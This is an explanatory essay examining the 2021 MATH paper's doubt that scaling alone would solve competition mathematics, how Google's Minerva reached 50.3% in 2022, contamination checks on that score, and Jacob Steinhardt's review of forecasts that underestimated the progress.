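# The 2021 MATH paper's doubt about scaling and Google's Minerva result

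## The MATH dataset and the 2021 extrapolation from small models

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, introduced MATH, a test for language models made up of 12,500 high school competition problems. Their best model got 6.9% of the test problems right, and they argued that it would be impractical to reach strong scores by making models bigger. Fifteen months later, in June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. Forecasters commissioned by co-author Jacob Steinhardt to predict progress on the test had expected a far lower score.

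A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Training improves its predictions by gradually adjusting numbers inside the network, called parameters. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters. All the models discussed here share one basic design, the Transformer. Most of their training is on general text, much of it from the internet, in a long first stage called pretraining.

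*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compares two common ways to apply a pretrained model to a particular task. Fine-tuning trains the model further, typically on thousands of examples of the task, which changes its parameters. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the parameters. The user puts some solved examples into the model's input, followed by a new problem, and the model continues the pattern.

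By 2021 researchers had good reason to expect larger models to solve most text tasks. The largest Transformer language models had grown from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, and Brown and colleagues noted that each increase had brought improvements. Their own model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, and on most of their tests scores rose fairly smoothly from the smallest version to the largest. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that scaling would solve MATH, but they expected it to work for nearly everything outside mathematics. They predicted that bigger models would soon solve LogiQA, a test of logical puzzles, if trends continued. They also found that GPT-3 got about 40% on the hardest items of a sequence-completion test resembling an IQ test, where average humans got about 20%.

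### The problems and the people who tried them

The problems come from decades of American contests, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. Hendrycks and colleagues assigned 7,500 to training and 5,000 to testing, across seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Every problem has a written solution and a difficulty level from 1 to 5, with 5 the hardest. The first few questions of an AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 1,324 level 5 problems in the test set, so they make up more than a quarter of the score.

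The *MATH* page in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, includes a short example: How many vertical asymptotes does the graph of y = 2/(x² + x − 6) have? The denominator factors into (x − 2)(x + 3), which is zero at x = 2 and x = −3, so the answer is 2.

Scoring is by exact match. A program finds the final answer in the model's output and compares it with the official one, allowing for harmless differences such as writing 0.5 for 1/2 or leaving out units. There is no partial credit, so a sound derivation with one slip at the end scores zero, while a correct answer reached by luck gets full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of such luck, in which a GPT-2 model (OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3) arrives at the correct minimum value of 8 through a chain of inequalities that makes no sense.

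To show how hard the problems are for people, six university students tried 20 chosen at random from the test set. They had an hour and no calculators. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, one who was ambivalent about it got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. A veteran of the national olympiad got 18, as did a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only errors were in arithmetic.

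These numbers have long been cited as "human performance on MATH", but they are too weak to support that description. All six people studied computer science. Four had co-written the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they wanted only a rough sense of the human level. With 20 problems, each one is worth five points, and a score of 8 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The one-hour limit also mattered, since it left three minutes per problem. One problem asked which number other than 15 has 225 as its square. Another asked for the minimum of a sum of two square roots, the second of which contained a further square root. The exercise does show that the test was hard for ordinary clever people in a hurry and not for specialists.

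### What the models scored

Since mathematics is a small share of online text, the authors also built a practice collection, AMPS (Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions). It holds over 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, the free online school, and about 5 million more that the authors generated with 100 scripts in the software Mathematica. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on AMPS and then fine-tuned them on the MATH training problems. GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's paid interface, which did not allow training on anything as large as AMPS. The authors therefore fine-tuned a mid-sized version on MATH alone and tested the rest with few-shot prompting. Hendrycks and colleagues reported these scores in the published version of the paper:

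| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | few-shot prompting | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | fine-tuning | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | few-shot prompting | 5.2% |

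The largest GPT-2 solved about 15% of the level 1 problems and about 4% of the level 5 problems. The full GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, did worse overall, but it had been shown eight solved examples, whereas GPT-2 had trained on millions.

All of these scores come from models that produced a final answer straight away. One would expect a model to do better if it could work through the problem on the page first, as people do, and the authors tried this with the largest GPT-2. Its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected a snowball effect, in which one wrong line leads the model into more wrong lines. Even correct working was of limited use to these models. When the authors gave the 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 the entire official solution except for the final answer, it still supplied that answer only about 40% of the time. (In fairness, the last step is not always obvious from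 the ones before.)

### The doubt and the case for it

Hendrycks and colleagues expressed their doubt in three forms, which are not equally strong.

The abstract makes the broadest claim, that increasing budgets and parameter counts "will be impractical" as a way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning "if scaling trends continue". This claim is conditional and covers budgets in general, but the experiments behind it varied only the number of parameters. Nobody in the study trained the same model on ten times more general text, for example.

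According to the MATH paper's introduction, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40% accuracy, assuming a log-linear trend in which accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each time model size grows tenfold.

The abstract of "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" concludes that "we will likely need new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". The introduction omits "likely" and states that large gains with practical resources will need such advances.

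The extrapolation was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2021, which went beyond one weak trend. Increasing model size had worked on neighbouring tasks but was visibly not working on MATH. A different kind of Transformer, BART, did no better than the smallest GPT-2. One GPT-2 model scored 6.0% with about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics forum added to its training, and 6.2% without them. In *Import AI 240*, an issue of his widely read AI newsletter, Jack Clark (2021) listed the language tests that had "melted in time" before new models, welcomed one that had not, and concluded, "We're a long, long way from solving it."

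The best support for the MATH paper's doubt about scaling came from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021). Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on it. They too assumed a log-linear trend, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of these much easier problems. For MATH, they expected current methods to require an "exorbitant" parameter count to reach even moderate scores. Using different data, both papers concluded that researchers should look for better methods. Cobbe and colleagues had already found one, which was to train a second model to judge candidate solutions, have the first model produce 100 of them, and keep the one ranked highest. This helped about as much as making the model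 30 times larger.

### Where 10^35 comes from

The two ends of the GPT-2 series are enough to rebuild the number. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters multiplies size by 15, which is 1.176 tenfold steps (the base-10 logarithm of 15). Accuracy rose by 1.5 points over that stretch:

1.5 points / 1.176 steps ≈ 1.28 points per tenfold step

(40 − 6.9) points / 1.28 points per step ≈ 26 steps

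1.5 × 10^9 parameters × 10^26 ≈ 1.5 × 10^35 parameters

That is more than 10^23 times the size of GPT-3. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate relies on a trend line spanning 26 orders of magnitude in model size, drawn from data that span only a little over one.

Extrapolating this far magnifies any error in the slope. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, chance alone makes the 1.5-point gain on the 5,000 test problems uncertain by roughly one point either way. The line would reach 40% at about 10^25 parameters if the gain were 2.4 points, and above 10^70 if it were 0.6 points. The two few-shot GPT-3 scores, 3.0% at 13 billion parameters and 5.2% at 175 billion, give a steeper line than the 1.5-point gain does, and it reaches 40% near 10^29.

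None of those models could ever exist, so if the straight-line trend holds, the paper's conclusion about scaling is right even with noise in the slope. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the trend holds, and there were reasons to doubt that it would.

Low exact-match accuracy can hide a lot of progress. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right, independently, 75% of the time, it will solve about 6% of such problems. If its reliability on each step rises to 91%, it will solve 39%, with most of that gain coming late in the improvement. Real problems are less tidy, but Cobbe and colleagues also observed that a single mistake tends to ruin a whole mathematical solution, and that their models had no way to recover from one. A flat stretch between 5% and 7% could be an early section of such a curve or a real dead end, and results from four small models are not enough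 to show which.

GPT-3's arithmetic had already improved sharply with scale. In Brown and colleagues' 2020 tests, the 13-billion-parameter model could add and subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time and scored under 10% on every harder type of arithmetic problem. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction. A line fitted to the smaller models' scores would have badly underestimated these results. But the same large model later scored 5.2% on MATH, so someone who expected the flat trend to continue could argue that the jump in arithmetic had already happened and had not helped.

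*TinyGSM* (2023) provides a cleaner test of the log-linear estimate that a score of 80% on GSM8K would require 10^16 parameters. It describes a model that reached 81.5% with 1.3 billion parameters, over seven million times fewer than the estimate, and attributes much of the result to good synthetic training problems. The model was also smaller than GPT-3, so a score of 80% did not require a model of that size.

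### Evidence against the extrapolation in the paper itself

Results in the MATH paper itself suggested that training data could substitute for model size. In the March 2021 version, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the largest GPT-2 with and without AMPS, a collection of exercises. The fine-tuned model scored 5.5% without AMPS and 6.9% with it. That 1.4-point gain was almost exactly the same as the gain from a 15-fold increase in parameters.

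In the published version, they replaced this with a comparison between two models. The smallest GPT-2, trained on AMPS, scored 5.4%, while the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, fine-tuned on MATH without AMPS, scored 5.2%. Adding AMPS, which is 23 gigabytes of practice problems, therefore raised accuracy about as much as using 130 times more parameters. That increase equals a little over two of the tenfold steps in the 10^35 calculation.

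The large model's 5.2% score is probably an error. It appears in the paper's text, but the results table gives 5.6%, which matches the average of the model's seven subject scores in the table. The 5.2% may have been copied by mistake from the full GPT-3's few-shot score. At 5.6%, the large model is slightly ahead of the small one instead of slightly behind, but "about as much" still describes the result.

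The factor of 130 is less certain because it depends on the authors' estimate that the GPT-3 version OpenAI sold as Curie had 13 billion parameters. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) presumed 6.7 billion for a later model of that name, which would make the factor 67. The comparison also mixes two model families. The March experiment is better evidence because it changed only the data, though its number is less impressive.

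AMPS raised the score at a fixed model size, but not to anywhere near 40%. The 10^35 calculation excludes such gains because it assumes that only the parameter count grows and everything else stays as it was in early 2021.

The experiment with written steps is open to a similar objection. Seven months after MATH appeared, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, four times the size of the largest GPT-2, on the easier problems of GSM8K. Written steps had lowered accuracy in the MATH experiment, but here they raised it. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its solution and 5.2% when it had to answer at once. Part of the gap may come from a calculator that the model could use within its written steps.

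Wei and colleagues then tested few-shot prompts whose examples included the reasoning, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Small models produced "fluent but illogical chains of thought". On GSM8K, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models, PaLM being a Google family with up to 540 billion parameters.

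By that standard GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters, was far too small to benefit from writing out its reasoning. GPT-3 was large enough, but the MATH paper prompted it with eight problems and only their final answers, omitting the solutions for lack of space, and capped its output at 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). No experiment in the paper let a model of that size write out its reasoning.

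## Minerva's result and which changes produced it

Google's researchers built Minerva by continuing to train PaLM on mathematical and scientific text (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). They started from PaLM's three existing sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (8B, 62B and 540B), and kept the network design and the training goal of predicting the next token.

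The new text totaled 38.5 billion tokens. A little over half came from papers on arXiv, the server where scientists post their work, and the rest came from web pages containing mathematics. Web pages keep formulas in special markup, and software that collects pages for training often strips it out, so the equations are lost. The Minerva team searched for pages that had the markup and saved the formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language that MATH also uses. They described this dataset as the main novelty of their paper.

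The 8B model trained on 164 billion tokens, roughly four passes through the training data, and the 62B model trained on 109 billion. The 540B model trained on 26 billion, less than one pass.

The team used few-shot prompting, showing Minerva the same four problems with worked solutions before each test question. The model then wrote its own solution in up to 512 tokens, compared with a limit of 20 for GPT-3 in 2021. A program checked the final answer, using algebra software to recognise equivalent forms such as 1/√3 and √3/3, which raised scores by about one point.

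### Majority voting

A language model can produce many different solutions to one problem if it picks each token with some randomness. In majority voting, the model writes a batch of solutions, and a program submits the most common final answer.

Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model writes 64 solutions. Twenty end in 12, nine end in 10, and the other 35 are spread over other wrong answers, none with more than five votes. A solution picked at random would be right only 31% of the time, but voting selects 12 because it is the most common answer. Voting can also hurt. If 14 solutions had shared the same mistake and only ten had reached 12, the vote would fail on a problem that a single attempt would sometimes solve.

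For voting, Lewkowycz and colleagues used 64 solutions per problem with the 540B model and 256 with the smaller ones. They also tried submitting the solution the model had given the highest probability. This method scored 23.8% with the 62B model, against 42.0% for voting under the same marking. They acknowledged that voting has drawbacks. It multiplies the computing needed per problem, and it only works where there is a definite final answer to count, so it is a poor fit for proofs.

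Voting chooses among the model's answers without changing the model. For 84.5% of the problems, at least one of the 62B model's 256 solutions ended in the right answer, and the team estimated that the figure would still exceed 68% after excluding answers that were right by luck. The model could often produce a correct solution that voting did not select.

### The scores

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority voting |
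|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

In the 540-billion-parameter model, the mathematical training raised the MATH score by 24.8 points, and voting added another 16.7. The smallest Minerva, giving one answer per problem, scored higher than the largest PaLM, though it had only about a sixtieth as many parameters.

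The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%, from 2021. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's newest public model, under the same conditions, and it scored 19.1%. So part of the improvement reported in June 2022 had already happened, but no one had published it.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured gains like these by how many times more training compute an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. For Minerva's mathematical training, they estimated a factor of more than 67 on mathematics tests, which is about the size ratio between the 540-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. For the training and voting together, they estimated more than 2,000. They worked from other people's published results and reported little confidence in any single estimate.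 The extra training used only around 10% as much compute as the original training.

### The 2021 trend line meets larger models

The MATH paper's doubt rested on a gain of 1.28 points for each tenfold increase in size. Extending that line from the largest GPT-2 to 540 billion parameters gives:

6.9 + 1.28 × log10(540 / 1.5) ≈ 10.2%

PaLM 540B, which is 360 times larger than any model on the original trend line, scored 8.8% on MATH. This was a fair test of the claim that size alone would do little, and the claim held up.

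The line's slope matched PaLM's results less well. PaLM gained about 3.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 8B and 62B, and about 4.7 between 62B and 540B. At 4.7 points per tenfold increase, plain PaLM would reach 40% at about 2 × 10^18 parameters. That is still over four million times the size of the 540B model, but 17 orders of magnitude below the 10^35 that Hendrycks and colleagues calculated.

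Mathematical training changed the slope far more. Minerva's single-answer scores rose by about 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters from 8B to 62B, and by about 6 from 62B to 540B. The 2021 calculation treated the slope as a property of the task, but the slope depended heavily on the models' training data.

Minerva 62B with voting, the first model in this table to pass 40%, had about a third as many parameters as GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues give training token counts of 780 billion for PaLM and 300 billion for GPT-3. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Minerva 62B, including its mathematical training, took only about 6% more compute to train than GPT-3 had in 2020. Nearly the same amount of training compute, used differently, was therefore enough to reach 43.4%, though voting takes additional compute at test time.

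Several things make these comparisons rougher than the arithmetic suggests:

- The 2021 line came from fine-tuned models, whereas PaLM's scores came from prompting. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 8B on MATH, its score rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, exactly what the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 had scored in 2021. A fine-tuned PaLM 540B might well have landed above the line. Fine-tuning Minerva 8B in the same way brought no gain.
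- The 540B model saw less than a quarter as many mathematical tokens as the 62B model. The fall from 16 points per step to 6 may reflect that shortfall and say little about size.
- Nothing in the table isolates chain of thought. The team describes one prompt for MATH, with worked solutions in it, and reports no scores for models that had to answer at once.

Chain of thought achieved little on these problems without the mathematical training. PaLM 540B scored only 8.8%, although it had worked examples to imitate and was well above the size at which Wei and colleagues had found that written reasoning helps.

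The effect of the data has been reproduced outside Google. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to Code Llama, an openly available model family, using 55 billion tokens of public mathematical text and code. Their 7B model rose from 4.5% to 18.0% on MATH, a gain of 13.5 points, close to Google's 12.6 at 8B. Their 34B model rose 12.8 points, from 12.2% to 25.0%, and reached 43.1% with voting. The gain did not grow with model size as Google's had, though the 34B model trained on a quarter as many tokens as the 7B.

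### Checks on whether the score was real

A score based on final answers can overstate a model's understanding. To measure this, Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62B model's solutions to 100 problems, 20 at each difficulty level. They estimated that 8% of solutions with a correct final answer had wrong or incomplete reasoning. The rate was under 5% at level 1 and 30% at level 5. The rates reported by level are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 correct answers per level and six faulty ones at level 5. With so small a sample, the true rate at level 5 could be from about 15% to 50%.

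An 8% discount would lower the 62B model's single-answer score from 27.6% to about 25%, so the main result would still hold. The issue matters more for anyone who wants to use the solutions. Wu (2022), one of Minerva's developers, called the lack of verification a clear limitation, especially for proofs, in *Minerva*, a thread on the forum of the proof-checking language Lean.

Memorization was the more serious worry, because MATH's problems and solutions had been on the web for years. The team ran three checks for it, all on the 62B model.

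Minerva's researchers took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the votes agreed most, because they expected memorized answers to produce strong agreement, and searched the mathematical web pages for similar passages. They read the 250 closest matches and found none of the 100 problems. The search did not cover the rest of the test set, the arXiv papers or PaLM's original training text.

Google's researchers also altered 20 problems that the model had solved, changing either the wording or the numbers. Minerva's accuracy did not clearly drop on the altered versions. The sample is small, but choosing problems the model had already solved would tend to make the originals look easier, which biases the comparison toward showing a drop.

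Finally, the Minerva researchers compared the model's solutions with the official ones. Only 160 of the 5,000 problems had a correct solution that closely matched the official text, and most of those were short. Removing solutions that resembled the official ones barely changed the voting score. One problem was to find the speed of a particle moving in a circle. The official solution divides the circumference by the time for one lap, while Minerva's takes a derivative.

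Recall plays some part in Minerva's results. On an Indian entrance exam question, its solution gave the variance of the first n natural numbers as (n² − 1)/12 without deriving it. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that remembered facts of this kind were crucial to Minerva's solutions. Recalling a formula, as many human contestants also do, is different from having seen the answer.

The 540B model's 65% score on Poland's national mathematics exam is hard to explain by leaked answers. Wu's announcement identifies the exam as the 2022 edition, which students sat in May, and the team had collected its training web pages by January.

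Later work gives more reason to suspect some overlap. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev and colleagues report long word-for-word matches between about 7% of MATH's test problems and their own training text. Their 34B model did no better on the matched problems overall, and at level 5 it solved 6.1% of the matched ones and 6.4% of the others. About half of all the matches were at level 5, whereas Google had searched its training data for the problems on which its model was most confident, which were probably easier. Using a stricter method, *MathPile* (2023) reports at least 195 exact occurrences of MATH test questions in OpenWebMath, a public collection that *Llemma* also used. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes that people also post reworded problems online, which text matching cannot reliably catch.

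The altered problems are therefore stronger evidence than the search, and a controlled experiment supports relying on them. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained small models on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models' scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models when the researchers changed the problems' wording or numbers. Those models had at most 344 million parameters, so a large model might behave differently, but memorization extensive enough to explain Minerva's score should have lowered its score on the altered problems.

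The evidence of contamination is much stronger for later models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that, given the first 60% of each problem's text, the Chinese open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the test, word for word. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked that method on 60 recent contest problems and found no false positives at that cut-off. Anand also searched the training text of OLMo 2, a fully open model, for 15-word stretches from MATH-500 and found them for 53% of the problems long enough to test. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers found Chinese translations of several MATH-500 problems in candidate training data, some of them reworked to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer, and removed them before training. None of this is direct evidence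 about Minerva, whose training text Google did not release, but it is a reason to trust a high MATH score from 2025 less than one from 2022.

### Did Minerva refute the doubt?

If the score was real, there are two ways to read it.

On one reading, the doubt about scaling was wrong. Minerva combined the standard Transformer and training goal with better-cleaned text, a prompt containing worked examples, and a vote among sampled answers. Hendrycks and colleagues had called for "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" in their conclusion, but it is hard to identify one among these methods. They had already tried two similar ideas with GPT-2 models. Training on forum mathematics had not helped, and having the models write out steps had made results worse. Similar ideas worked in 2022 with far more text and models up to 360 times larger, which suggests that the earlier attempts had lacked scale.

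On the other reading, the doubt was correct and Minerva supplied the changes beyond scale that the MATH paper had called for. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued against "simply" increasing budgets and parameter counts, and PaLM 540B, the result of simply increasing them, scored 8.8%. They also predicted that writing out solutions could raise accuracy once models were no longer misled by their own mistakes. Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting both appeared after the MATH paper, and better data raised the 540B model's score more than either size or voting did.

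Whether Minerva's result refutes the MATH paper's doubt about scaling depends largely on what counts as an "algorithmic advancement". The doubt was wrong if the term means only a new kind of network or a new way of training one, because Minerva needed neither. But Minerva used at least three changes in method that raise the score at a given model size, so the doubt still stands if those count.

The broad meaning is too generous because it would count AMPS, the practice collection that Hendrycks and colleagues had already built, and they still said that large gains would need new advances. It also makes the claim very hard to refute, since almost no record-setting model differs from its predecessor in size alone. But the narrow meaning is a little unfair because it leaves out chain of thought, which is simple to explain but was a real discovery about how to use large models.

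The table doesn't support crediting scale or method alone, because each increased the gain from the other. Mathematical training added 12.6 points at 8B and 23.2 at 62B. Going from 8B to 540B added 7.3 points without that training and 19.5 with it. The MATH paper was right that more parameters alone would not be enough. It was wrong to suppose that the missing pieces would be hard to find, since researchers assembled them in 15 months from fairly simple parts.

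In July 2022, Steinhardt, who had co-written the MATH paper, also attributed Minerva's result to a combination of chain-of-thought prompting, more mathematical data, web scraping that preserved formulas, majority voting and large models. He estimated that going from 62B to 540B parameters added about 7 points and that voting added almost 17, and he expected further gains from size alone to be expensive. He said that he, like most people, had significantly underestimated the rate of progress, and he didn't claim that the result had vindicated the paper.

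## The 2021 forecasts and Steinhardt's review a year later

Steinhardt could say how far people had underestimated progress because his research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts in advance. From August to the end of September 2021, the group took entries for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

Forecasters had to predict the best published score on four tests as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025:

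- MATH, where the record stood at 6.9%.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high school, college and professional exams in 57 subjects. The record was 49.8%.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, in which a model sorts small photographs into ten categories after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to mislead it.
- Something Something v2, in which a model names the simple action in a short video clip, such as putting one object on another.

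By Steinhardt's count, 60 to 70 people took part. Each test carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four deadlines. (The contest also had two questions about computing power, which he left out of his review.)

Each forecaster entered a full probability distribution. For example, a forecaster might put half the probability below 13%, making 13% the median, and 90% of it between 8% and 22%, making that range the 90% credible interval. Professional forecasters typically earn the most, on average, by entering what they believe, and earn less if they overstate their certainty.

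Steinhardt later quoted the rules in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. A MATH score counted if a paper or a company's official announcement reported it by the deadline, even if the company did not release the model. The model could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it on anything except the test problems. Steinhardt would settle unclear cases.

The crowd's median forecasts for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post from August 2021, Steinhardt wrote that this progress was much faster than he had expected. He wasn't sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He said he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that got more than half the problems right. The crowd's trend implied 80% by about 2028, and he wrote that this "still just seems wild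 to me". Still, he assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and he raised his expectations for the next four years.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong track record, thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join. He entered the contest himself and gave slower forecasts than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress.

### The first results

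Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, compared the forecasts with the results three days after the first deadline.

| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

The crowd had expected the MATH record to rise by 5.8 points, and it rose by 43.4. Minerva's score was within the range of roughly 40% to 60% that the crowd had given for June 2025, three years early. On MMLU, the crowd had expected a gain of about 7 points, and the actual gain was about 18.

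If forecasters judge their 90% intervals well, one result in ten should fall outside them. For four independent results, the chance of two or more misses is:

1 − 0.9^4 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3 ≈ 5%

Better language models drove both the MATH and MMLU results, so the two were not independent and the true chance is somewhat higher. Two misses out of four is therefore only moderate evidence of overconfidence, but the size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence.

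### Steinhardt's lessons

Progress fell short of the median forecast only in robustness to attack. Steinhardt found this "somewhat worrying", because it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly while its safety properties advanced slowly.

The four scores are solid data, but a conclusion about safety in general goes well beyond them, because it relies on a single image test. The result on that test was 3.8 points below the median and inside the interval, which is an unremarkable forecasting error. The small rise in the record is better evidence for Steinhardt's worry. In March 2021, Rebuffi and Gowal (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported 64.2% on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. They used no outside training images, and some earlier models that did use them had already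 done at least as well. So if the contest set the same limit on the attacker, the record rose by at most 2.4 points between March 2021 and June 2022, while the MATH record rose by more than 40.

Steinhardt also concluded that the forecasters had done better than he had. Before anyone knew the results, he had written publicly that their forecasts were surprisingly high, which supports his conclusion. But he hadn't published numerical forecasts of his own, so nobody can score his accuracy against theirs.

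Steinhardt's claim that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse rests mostly on anecdote. He thought he expected somewhat faster progress than most researchers, and some of his students thought the gap was larger. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. In *AI forecasting two years in*, his review the following year, he still described the evidence about experts as anecdotal. Some written evidence also supports the claim. In 2021, Jack Clark's newsletter and OpenAI's GSM8K paper both treated high MATH scores as remote, but neither gave a probability or a date.

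Steinhardt concluded that researchers who disagreed should register forecasts for the coming year. This is good advice whether or not he was right about the median researcher, because nobody can check that claim without registered forecasts. He registered his own within weeks, after a one-hour exercise with his research group.

### Were the forecasters simply bad at this?

Steinhardt took seriously the possibility that the contest showed only that Hypermind's forecasters were careless or unqualified. His reasons were that the prizes were small, that the entry form restricted what people could say, and that the forecasters may have lacked the right skills.

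The prizes were small. Steinhardt estimated an average of $20 per participant for each test and deadline, but the 2022 forecasts earned less because later deadlines paid more. Lifland's notes on the contest put the 2022 prizes at $3,000 out of a total of $30,000. Split evenly over six questions, that is $500 each, or about $8 per participant. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, Lifland reports finishing 70th out of 146, a higher participant count that suggests even less money per head. The counts may differ because some people skipped questions. The fixed prize pool also gave forecasters a reason not to share their thinking, and Lifland saw very little discussion on the question pages.

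Hypermind's entry form limited how wide a forecaster's distribution could be. Lifland and Steinhardt both complained about this in 2021, before the results were known. Lifland considered the limits arbitrary and advised readers to look mainly at his medians.

Steinhardt's first reply was that Lifland, whom he called a superforecaster, had posted a MATH forecast that made 50.3% look even more extreme than the crowd's forecast did, and that Lifland had not complained about the cap on that question. Lifland pointed out in the comments that the chart in Steinhardt's post was for a different question, though he said the right one was "not really more flattering". He also questioned the label because he wasn't officially a superforecaster, though some people now use the term for anyone with a good general record.

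Lifland's correction supports Steinhardt on MATH but weakens his case on MMLU. Lifland had not reached the cap for MATH. A more flexible form would have led him to put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap could not have caused the MATH error, because it limited only the width of a forecast, and anyone could still have chosen a higher median. For MMLU, Lifland saw a 40% chance that a more flexible form would have brought the result inside his own 90% interval, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd's. If so, only one of the four results was a real miss, and even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would produce at least one miss in four about a third of the time.

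Steinhardt's other reply was a separate forecast, which he bought from the forecasting team Samotsvety for about $2,500. He chose the team for its track record and its interest in AI, and it used software that accepted any probability distribution. In Samotsvety's forecast of the best MATH score in 2026, Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile. The team therefore saw roughly a one-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be higher.

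The comparison with Samotsvety is the best evidence against blaming Hypermind's crowd. Samotsvety's median for 2026 must have been below 50.3%, while the crowd's median for 2025 was 52%. Samotsvety's forecasters had better pay, better tools and more knowledge of AI than the crowd, yet they expected slower progress. The comparison has two weaknesses. Samotsvety gave no number for 2022, so Steinhardt had to infer that Minerva's score would have been far out in the tail of its forecast. Lifland also describes Samotsvety as his own team, so Steinhardt's two checks may not be fully independent.

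Steinhardt criticized the forecasters more sharply in a later online discussion, writing that they had not seemed especially good at AI questions, "or else just weren't trying hard enough". He still thought the result was surprising, because the specialists he hired as a check were surprised too.

### The deadline-day problem

Google announced Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day of the first deadline. Steinhardt had heard that this was a coincidence. If Google had waited one more day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd's median would have been 5.8 points too high. Steinhardt would then have reported in his review that forecasters had overestimated progress on MATH.

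The 19.1% from OpenAI's davinci-002 would not have counted, because it first appeared in the Minerva paper by Lewkowycz and colleagues. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% was almost exactly halfway between the published record on June 29 and the score a publicly available model could already reach.

If the result had been announced a day later, on July 1, it would have counted toward the 2023 deadline. It would still have beaten that deadline's median forecast of 21% by 29 points, with a year to spare, and it would also have beaten the 2024 median. The timing affected which of the crowd's forecasts failed first, but it has little bearing on whether the crowd underestimated progress.

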